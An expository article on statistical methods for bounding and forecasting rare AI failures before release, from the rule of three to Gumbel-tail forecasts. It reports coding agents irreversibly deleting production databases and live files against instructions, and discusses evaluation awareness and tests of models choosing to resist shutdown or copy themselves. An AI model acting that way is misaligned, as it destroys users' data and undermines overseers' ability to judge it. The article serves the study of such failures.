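# Testing for rare AI failures under conditions that evaluators cannot observe

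## Rare failures and why evaluators cannot see them

An evaluator who tests an AI system before release runs it on a limited number of tasks and infers from the results how it will behave in use. This inference is fairly reliable for frequent failures but weak for a failure that happens once in a million uses, or only while some outside service is down, because the test will probably contain no example. The evaluator may be the developer's own test team, a government institute or a company deciding whether to buy. Each must judge the risk of a failure they have not seen and may be unable to produce in a test. Other engineers have long had the same problem. US bridge inspectors, for instance, must rate bridges for scour, the erosion of the riverbed around a foundation by moving water. Scour is worst during floods, when nobody can get near enough to look.

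The systems are mostly language models, which generate text in reply to a query, and agents, which are language models that use tools (such as a file system, a browser or a database) to carry out many steps for a user in one session.

### Failures, failure rates and conditions of use

An evaluator has to decide what counts as a failure before counting failures. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a language model to judge agent sessions and instructs it to describe behaviour that a reader of the session record can observe, such as changing the wrong file, rather than a mental state, such as misunderstanding the task. An agent that lacks a permission has failed if it conceals the problem or carries on as though the step had worked, but not if it reports the problem.

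The failure rate is the probability that one use of the system (a query, conversation or session) ends in the specified failure. The unit matters because one agent session can contain a great many model replies, so the rate per reply will look far smaller than the rate per session. In aviation the unit is the flight hour, and the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion hours. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites this target as a model for AI.

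A failure rate also depends on the operating distribution, the mix of inputs and conditions that the system encounters in real use. The same model can fail at different rates for students and database administrators. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) points out that test queries often come from a different distribution than real ones. Developers can narrow the gap with data from a beta test, but those data become outdated as use changes over time.

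The operating distribution includes stress conditions, which are unusual states of the inputs, tools, load or surroundings in which failure is much more likely. Some are easy to produce. For example, Rabanser and colleagues run an agent on a set of tasks, run it again while injecting tool timeouts and error responses, and divide the second accuracy by the first. This method works when the evaluator has thought of the condition and can simulate it. A hidden worst case is a severe failure whose triggering condition evaluators do not know, cannot recreate or cannot observe.

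### How scale changes the meaning of "rare"

If ε is the failure rate and n the number of uses, the expected number of failures is n × ε. At one failure per million queries, a service that answers a million queries a day averages one failure a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives this example in a footnote. The footnote treats the expected number of failures as equal to the chance of at least one failure, which is a good approximation only when n × ε is well below 1. If queries fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about 63% a day in this example. More than one day in three passes without a failure, but the chance of a month without one is negligible.

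Jones and colleagues say a typical evaluation set has hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A set of 1,000 queries is a millionth of the daily traffic of a model that processes a billion queries a day.

A "rare" condition can also involve many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described conversations that raise mental health concerns as extremely rare, and estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI had more than 1 billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). At a billion users, 0.15% would be 1.5 million people, though this figure counts difficult situations rather than failures by the model.

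### Rarity across inputs, across outputs and in time

Two systems can have the same failure rate for different reasons. Suppose system A always fails on one query in a million, while system B has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any query. Both fail once per million queries on average. An evaluator needs more varied queries to find the fault in A, since repeating harmless ones is useless, but can find the fault in B by repeating any query often enough.

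System B is possible because language models normally choose each word at random, weighted by probability, so the same query can produce different replies. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces the failure under repeated sampling. The failure rate is the average elicitation probability over the operating distribution, at least when the surroundings stay the same. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) divides earlier research the same way, into methods aimed at rare outcomes across inputs and methods aimed at rare events in random generation.

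Angell and colleagues measured how much harmful behavior evaluators can miss when they check only one reply per request. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without any wording designed to get around the models' safety training. They first generated one reply per request, always using the most likely next word, and then sampled 10,000 random replies per request. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 1.6% to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, it rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

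Part of that rise may come from the switch to random sampling rather than the number of replies. False flags from the automatic judge could also contribute. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, independently each time, about 63% of safe requests would get at least one flag. The Olmo result is well below that, so false flags must have been rarer, at least on that model's replies. The experiment is good evidence that a model which refuses once may comply on a later try, but weaker evidence about exact rates.

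Failures can also be rare in time, with none for months and then one event that affects many sessions at once. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a mild case. From August 5, 2025, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. Engineers made a routine load-balancing change on August 29, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the errors were also concentrated on particular users. About 30% of those who used the company's coding agent in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

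Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for many failures that happen at once because of a shared cause. Such failures make the usual reasoning about sample size less reliable, because it assumes that test sessions are independent. If an evaluator runs 100,000 sessions in one afternoon without an outage, the sessions provide a large sample of queries and replies but only one afternoon's evidence about outages.

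### Four obstacles

The simplest obstacle is that a failure may be too rare to appear in the sample. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) discusses deployment simulation, which replays the openings of past real conversations to a new model and measures how it continues them. The paper illustrates the method's limits with a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has roughly a one in ten chance of containing it. If the simulation finds no such failure, the evaluator can put an upper limit on the failure rates compatible with the evidence, but can't rule the failure out.

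In other cases the evaluator could run enough samples but cannot recreate the condition, which may depend on an outside company's service, how busy the servers are, or timing. Anthropic traced another of its 2025 problems to a compiler, the software that turns a model's operations into instructions for a chip. The bug sometimes produced completely wrong results when the system selected the most likely next words, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). The results also depended on what ran just before or after, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers suspected that the bug also affected Sonnet 4. They never reproduced it there but withdrew the change anyway.

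Timing caused a similar problem in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in the company's coding agent that affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. When the user came back, the software discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn instead of just once, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The change that introduced the bug had passed human and automated code review, several layers of tests and use by the company's own staff. Engineers needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. An automated test that runs without a pause would never trigger this bug.

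A system can also behave differently because someone is testing it, even if it cannot recognise the test. The compiler bug behaved differently depending on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. An unrelated change to the display suppressed the idle-session bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. With language models, another possible cause is evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. For example, an agent that notices placeholder customer names in a database might take more or less care with the data than it would with real records.

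Finally, the failure may have happened already, in records that nobody can inspect or grade correctly. Anthropic reported that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, which kept the engineers from examples they needed. Even with access, a person or an automated grader must decide which conversations contain a failure. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge model responses in mental health conversations, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

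Grading errors matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a failure occurs in 1 conversation in 10,000, and a grader is right 99% of the time on both good and bad conversations. In a million conversations, the grader would catch 99 of the 100 failures. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,900 conversations, producing 9,999 false alarms. Only about one flag in a hundred would be real, so an evaluator who estimated the failure rate from the raw count of flags would overstate it a hundredfold. OpenAI makes the same point with a medical test for a rare disease. A stricter standard for flagging reduces false alarms but usually misses more real failures.

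### What an average score leaves out

Ordinary benchmark scores are averages, so a model can score well and still be inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested this with questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in families of four closely related variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and could produce at least one right answer in every family. When a model had to be right consistently across a family, the average for these five fell to about 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

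Much of the drop comes from compounding. If each of four independent tries has a 97% chance of success, all four succeed 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The drop still matters because a user who relies on a system every day needs every try to succeed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that solving a task once does not establish that a computer-operating agent will solve it again.

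The percentages do not measure failure rates in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts, which biases the set towards known weaknesses. They also left out tools and multi-step work so that the results would reflect the model alone. The scores are also changing. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models improved significantly on the benchmark over the six months before its release.

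Averages also weigh a formatting slip the same as a deleted database. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score for agents. They worry that if safety were averaged with everything else, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still score well.

### An invented coding agent

Consider a coding agent that handles 10 million sessions a month. A storage outage touches 1 session in 20,000. During an outage the agent irreversibly deletes user data in 1 session in 100, and for simplicity it never does so otherwise. The overall failure rate is the probability of meeting the stress condition times the probability of failing under it:

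1/20,000 × 1/100 = 1/2,000,000

An agent that runs 10 million sessions a month and fails in one of every 2 million fails five times a month on average. These failures happen when the agent deletes data during an outage, which it does in 1% of the 500 sessions that outages affect each month.

These numbers are fictional. The evaluator does not know how often sessions have an outage or how the agent behaves during one, and may not suspect that outages matter.

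This type of failure does occur. Rabanser and colleagues mention the AI assistant of the coding platform Replit, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a case in which a developer gave a coding agent 11 repair jobs to do on copies of the files. Ten went smoothly. The last involved a test environment with 614 folders that were pointers to the live files. While clearing out the environment, the agent followed the pointers and deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes. The account is based on one user's Reddit post, since deleted, but like the invented example, it involves an agent that works normally until it meets an unusual state of its surroundings.

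Five failures a month is also only an average. If outages are short and scattered, the deletions will happen a few at a time. But if one large outage a year accounts for all 6,000 affected sessions, the agent deletes data in about 60 sessions during that outage and in none for the rest of the year. An evaluator who examined every session from a month without the outage would find no deletions.

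## What a test without failures proves

If each run fails independently with probability p, a test of n runs has no failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of 100 runs has no failures about 90% of the time, and a test of 1,000 runs has none about 37% of the time.

### The rule of three and the exact bound

An evaluator has to reason in the other direction, from a clean test to the failure rates that could have produced it. The usual method is to find the rate at which a clean test would have been only 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

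p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996. Statisticians call it the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A test of 1,000 runs with no failures gives an upper bound of about 0.3% at 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

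The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of a test without failures would have been at most 5%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on how plausible different rates were before the test.

The Clopper-Pearson bound extends the same reasoning to tests with failures. If the evaluator saw k failures in n runs, the upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have been 5% likely. Zero failures in 520 runs gives 0.57%, while one failure gives 0.91%. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use this bound in *CORE-RL* to vet control software whose supplier does not reveal how it works. They chose it because its guarantee holds for any sample size and any true rate, whereas intervals based on the normal distribution are unreliable near zero. After a test with no failures,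 the simplest of those intervals has zero width, so an evaluator who relied on it would conclude that failure is impossible.

A test without failures gives a lower bound of zero on the failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports this result for a language model that produced no harmful replies in the sample. Such a test cannot distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails slightly less often than the upper bound.

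The guarantee holds only if the runs are independent and come from the same distribution, the system stays unchanged, and the evaluator recognises failures. If the system is repaired during testing, earlier runs may no longer count. If a grader catches only half of the failures, the upper bound on the total failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

### How often an unsafe system passes

Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight widely used evaluation suites. If a model's true rate of harmful replies is 0.1%, the chance of a clean result is 0.999³¹³, or 73.1%, on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts and 59.4% on AdvBench's 520. Kaur calls this chance the false-certification probability. Getting it below 5% takes 2,995 prompts and getting it below 1% takes 4,603, while the largest of the eight suites has 2,100.

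The table gives the chance of a test without failures for several failure rates and test sizes. The last row is for the invented coding agent, whose failures we treat as independent for now.

| True failure rate | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
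| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 2 million | 99.97% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95.1% |

Even a test of 100,000 sessions would probably miss the coding agent's fault. An evaluator would need about 6 million sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion.

The audit examines the size of the suites, not the safety of any model. Kaur assumed the harm rates, and the suites serve different purposes. One measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice test. But a clean result can still support some claims. Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5% when the true harm rate is 1%. For rarer failures, a developer can report the upper bound on the rate, such as "below 0.57%", which is more informative than "no harmful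 outputs observed".

That bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary conversations, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

### Rates too low for any affordable benchmark

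How much should a clean test change an evaluator's mind? Kaur considers an evaluator who is choosing between two possibilities, a failure rate of p and a rate half as high. The relevant number is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clean test at the higher rate divided by the chance at the lower rate:

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np/2)

The evaluator multiplies their earlier odds on the higher rate by this ratio to get the new odds. With 520 prompts, no failures and p = 1%, the odds fall about fourteenfold, which is strong evidence against the higher rate. With p = 1 in 100,000, the same test lowers the odds by less than 0.3%.

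The test needs about 1.39/p prompts to halve the odds. If an evaluator can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a test without failures cannot halve the odds when the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 (1 in 72,000). Kaur argues that for failures this rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

The exact cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since it depends on the budget and would be half as high if the alternative were a system that never fails. Replies from small models also take little compute. Angell and colleagues sampled more than 3 million per model, although these came from only 313 requests. A bigger budget lowers the cut-off only in proportion, so a failure ten times rarer needs ten times as many independent runs. A targeted search may be more efficient, but how much we learn from finding nothing then depends on how likely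 the search was to find a failure that exists. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, point out that an unsuccessful search does not by itself give a failure rate with a confidence guarantee.

### Older limits from safety-critical software

Engineers working on aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit runs for about 10 billion hours between failures on average, so waiting for one failure would take over 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

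Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) using Bayesian statistics, which start from a probability distribution over possible failure rates (the prior) and update it with the test results. They showed that for an observer with no useful prior knowledge, a system that has run for t hours without failure has an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing. To claim a median time to failure of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing, an observer must essentially have believed that figure before the test began.

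They also explained why software engineers can't rely on safety margins as other engineers do. A beam that holds ten tonnes will normally hold nine. Software often fails because of a particular combination of events rather than an excessive load, so a program that passes a harsh test may still fail a mild one.

Under the rule of three, an evaluator needs three billion runs without a failure to show that an AI system fails less than once in a billion runs. The invented agent would need 25 years of traffic to complete that many runs, during which it neither failed nor changed. If each run took one minute, an evaluator running 10,000 copies in parallel would finish in about seven months.

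Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They wrote that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the checking program recognises wrong results. They also denied having set any universal limit on what engineers can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They said the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

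### Conservative Bayesian inference

The simple bound doesn't account for anything the evaluator knew before the test, including how the system was built. The evaluator can use this knowledge with Bayesian statistics, but normally needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of failure rates. Few people could justify such a prior, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's exact shape.

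Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a partial prior belief, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. Many priors fit that belief, so the method returns the lowest confidence in the desired claim that any of them would give after the test.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, worked this out for self-driving cars. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let p be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After a clean test, the least favourable prior has only two points. It puts probability θ exactly at ε, which makes the good systems as bad as the belief allows. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above p, where an unacceptable system has the best chance of passing. After n clean miles, confidence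 that the rate is below p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here p is the human fatality rate, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, and ε is one hundredth of p. To reach 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, the classical method needs 275 million miles without a fatality. The conservative Bayesian method needs 69 million if the assessor was 90% confident of this before the test, and 476 million if the assessor was 10% confident.

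The Bayesian method's reduction in mileage comes entirely from the prior belief. Solving the formula for n shows that the two methods need about the same mileage when θ is close to one half. At a θ of 95%, the Bayesian method requires no driving, because the assessor already has the required confidence. The main dispute is therefore about what could justify θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest evidence from a relatively simple safety subsystem that does not use machine learning and that engineers can verify separately. For a coding agent, this might be a permission check that blocks permanent deletions. No amount of failure-free testing can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor expressed no belief about failure rates below ε.

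In return, the assessor gets a probability for the failure rate itself, which the rule of three cannot provide. The method can also predict future performance. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the lowest justified probability that a given number of future uses will all succeed. Under a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 clean uses give about a 99% chance that the next 46 will also succeed. The paper then keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three broad ranges of failure rates and assumes the worst within each range. Under those assumptions, the same claim requires about 39,000 to 47,000 clean uses. Most of the first result's apparent strength therefore came from details of the prior that an assessor might be unable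 to defend.

A conservative analysis does not guard against every source of error. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines records that count a vehicle monitor's failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms. It finds that even cautious use of such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. The paper also describes earlier work on staged deployment, which limits the number of uses at first and allows more as the record of safe operation grows. This reduces the harm from a mistaken prior while there is still little evidence.

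### Agents that act in many steps

Suppose an agent makes 3,000 individual tool calls without a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate per call is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If a session has 200 calls, each with an independent 0.1% chance of failure, about 18% of sessions will contain at least one failure (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰).

Tests for dangerous abilities often divide a long task into milestones. The evaluator starts the agent from a prepared state before each milestone and checks whether it can complete that part. Here the evaluator hopes the agent will be unable to finish, so a clean result is one in which it never passes a milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the meaning of such a result depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt goes wrong.

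In a published test, two Gemini 1.0 models attempted a task with four milestones, and each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. A reanalysis found that, at 97.5% confidence, those results are still compatible with a success chance of about 8.8% at each milestone. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, which at 8.8% each has a probability of about 6 in 100,000. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, however many failures come in between.

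The number of attempts an agent can make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1% depends on whether it keeps its progress after a failure. Each try at a milestone counts as one attempt. If every failure causes a full reset, the test results support a limit of 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, they support a limit of only 10. An evaluator who reports the forty failed runs without saying what happens after a failure leaves out the fact that matters most for persistent agents.

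The calculation assumes that success rates from prepared states are at least as high as those in deployment, whatever has happened earlier in the attempt. The test does not check this assumption, and the paper gives a simple case where it fails. Suppose a task has two milestones, and the agent passes both when a hidden condition holds and neither otherwise. If the condition holds in a fraction r of deployments, separate tests would show a success rate of r at each milestone. Multiplying these rates would give r² for the whole task, but the true rate is r. If r is 1%, the multiplication understates the risk a hundredfold.

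### When runs are not independent

Hidden conditions like this cause problems for every method above, and so do similar prompts. Benchmarks often contain many prompts written from the same template, and a model that handles one will probably handle the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 25 prompts per group and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur warns that this correction is only a rough guide for rare failures, and that a statistical model that represents the correlation directly is better for them.

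Sampling several replies to each prompt causes the same difficulty. Kaur cites the report for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which found problems on 4 of 328 prompts after sampling five replies to each. Counting by prompt gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with a problem. But users receive individual replies, and the rate per reply cannot be calculated because the report does not give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640.

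In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao studied an assessor who is unsure whether test results are independent. They added a second unknown to conservative Bayesian inference, the probability that one failure follows another. If the assessor gives any weight to positive correlation, tests without failures at first raise the justified confidence in a low failure rate but eventually lower it.

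A good but imperfect system should eventually fail. If it never does, the assessor has to take more seriously the possibility that the results would be clean however reliable the system was, for example because the test cases are unusually easy or the checker misses failures. A few isolated failures can therefore be more reassuring than none, because they rule out the extreme case in which every result repeats the one before. The effect is weaker for software simple enough that it might contain no faults, since a faultless system would also never fail, but few people would think that possible for a language model.

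Suppose the invented coding agent's storage outage happens once in ten months and affects 5,000 sessions, and the agent deletes data in 50 of them. The average failure rate is still 1 in 2 million. An evaluator who examines the nine months without an outage sees 90 million sessions with no failures, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 30 million, which is one-fifteenth of the true rate.

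If deletions were independent, the evaluator would expect 45 of them in nine months, and the chance of seeing none would be effectively zero. But if outages arrive at random, once every ten months on average, about 41% of nine-month periods contain no outage. The method would then produce a bound below the true rate in about 41% of periods, when it should do so in at most 5%.

Counting months instead of sessions would be safer. Nine months without a damaging outage suggest, at 95% confidence, that such outages happen no more than once every three months. If the evaluator also knows that an outage affects at most 5,000 sessions, and assumes that the agent might delete data in all of them, the bound becomes 5,000 failures per 30 million sessions, or 1 in 6,000. This is 5,000 times weaker than the first bound, but the true rate does lie below it. To tighten it, the evaluator would need to know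 how the agent behaves during an outage, which the nine clean months don't show.

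## Forecasting failures from near misses

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close a model came to failing. Suppose two models each refuse all 1,000 harmful requests in a test. The rule of three gives both the same upper bound on the failure rate, 0.3%. But if the riskiest request had a 1 in 20 chance of getting a harmful reply from one model and a 1 in a billion chance from the other, the first model came much closer to failing.

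A request's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that the model's reply to it is a failure. An evaluator can estimate p by sampling, say, 100 replies to the request and counting the failures. If the failure is one exact sentence, multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each word of that sentence takes less computation, because it requires no sampling. This method also measures probabilities far too small to show up in 100 samples.

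### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

The method that Jones and colleagues published in February 2025 uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small evaluation set to predict the highest ones in a much larger deployment. The evaluator:

1. Draws m queries from the distribution expected in deployment and estimates p for each.
2. Converts each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
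3. Ranks the scores and assumes that a fraction S of all queries, roughly i/m, would score above the i-th highest. The evaluator then fits a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
4. Extends the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of deployment queries, reads off the score and converts it back into a probability.

A straight line on this scale means −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues compare the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down.

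The expectation of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, log S is nearly linear far out in the tail, which gives the "Gumbel-tail method" its name. Jones and colleagues argue for this type by analogy with model training, where error falls predictably as computing power grows. They reason that searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy is loose, so the case for the method depends mainly on whether its forecasts are accurate.

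Suppose, for example, that the one-in-100 query has p = 0.0001 and the one-in-1,000 query has p = 0.001. With natural logarithms, −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. The forecast lowers −log p by a quarter of its previous value for each further tenfold increase in rarity.

| One query in | −log p | Score ψ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
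| 10,000 | 5.18 | −1.65 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | −1.07 | 5.4% |

An evaluator who sampled one reply to each of 1,000 such queries would very probably see no failures, yet the forecast for the worst query in a million is about 5%. This forecast is sensitive to its inputs. If the one-in-1,000 query had p = 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the forecast would fall to 1.4%, and with p = 0.002 it would rise to 15%. Fitting the line to ten points rather than two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

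### Worst query, frequency and total risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n deployment queries. In the example, it is 5.4% for a million queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. In the example, about one query in 6.6 million would fail more than a tenth of the time.

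The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The aggregate risk can be high even when each query is fairly safe. In the example, the riskiest 1% of a million queries would produce about five failures on average, so the aggregate risk is over 99%. Nearly half of those failures would come from queries with a failure probability p between 0.0001 and 0.001, because there are so many of them. A developer who found and blocked the worst few queries would barely reduce the total.

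### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments concerned misuse. For each of 19 dangerous substances (10 chemical and 9 biological), Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training to write 100,000 queries meant to extract instructions. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast worst-query risk in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with the measured values.

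The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the evaluation scores, so ordinary queries determine most of the curve's shape. The Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten highest scores. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
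| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, but most worst-query forecasts were closer than that. They were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

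Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it because it makes a release look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method tended to overestimate risk.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller check, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were much larger, which leaves less room for error on this scale.

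They also tested the method on ordinary rather than hostile use. They wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The Gumbel-tail method's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When they averaged over ten questions at a time, the method's advantage mostly disappeared.

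These models all date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. The deployments were also small enough to measure, at most a thousand times the size of the evaluation set, so the results do not show how accurate the line remains at billions of queries. Most importantly, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same distribution, whereas real attackers change their approach when a model refuses, and users find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues left such shifts to later work, and suggested that developers could keep updating the forecast after release to provide a live warning.

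### Three sources of forecast error

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains mathematically why forecasts from near misses go wrong. It splits the error into a rank term, a curvature term and an occupancy term.

The rank term is sampling noise. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the one-in-1,000 score, but by chance it may be the one-in-300 or the one-in-5,000 score. Apart from its scale, this noise has the same distribution for every model. When the method fits a line through ten points, the noise raises forecasts on average, which may be why Jones and colleagues saw fewer underestimates than overestimates.

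The curvature term arises when the tail bends. The forecast is too high if scores beyond the evaluation set climb more slowly than the line, and too low if they climb faster.

The occupancy term arises when deployment contains a rare kind of query that the evaluation set lacks. The line then describes only the common kinds, and the forecast can be far too low. A better fitting method can't correct this. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, nobody can predict the rare scores from the common ones alone.

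### Forecasts on real prompts

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of the same work, described over-prediction as typical. In the later version, Schwarzer and Niekum report a less reassuring result from tests on eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the largest over a hundred times the size of the smallest. They took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and scored each prompt by the probability that a model's response would begin with a word from a list of offensive words.

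With 44 evaluation prompts, the median forecast for each of the eleven models was too low at one or more deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was worst, the true highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

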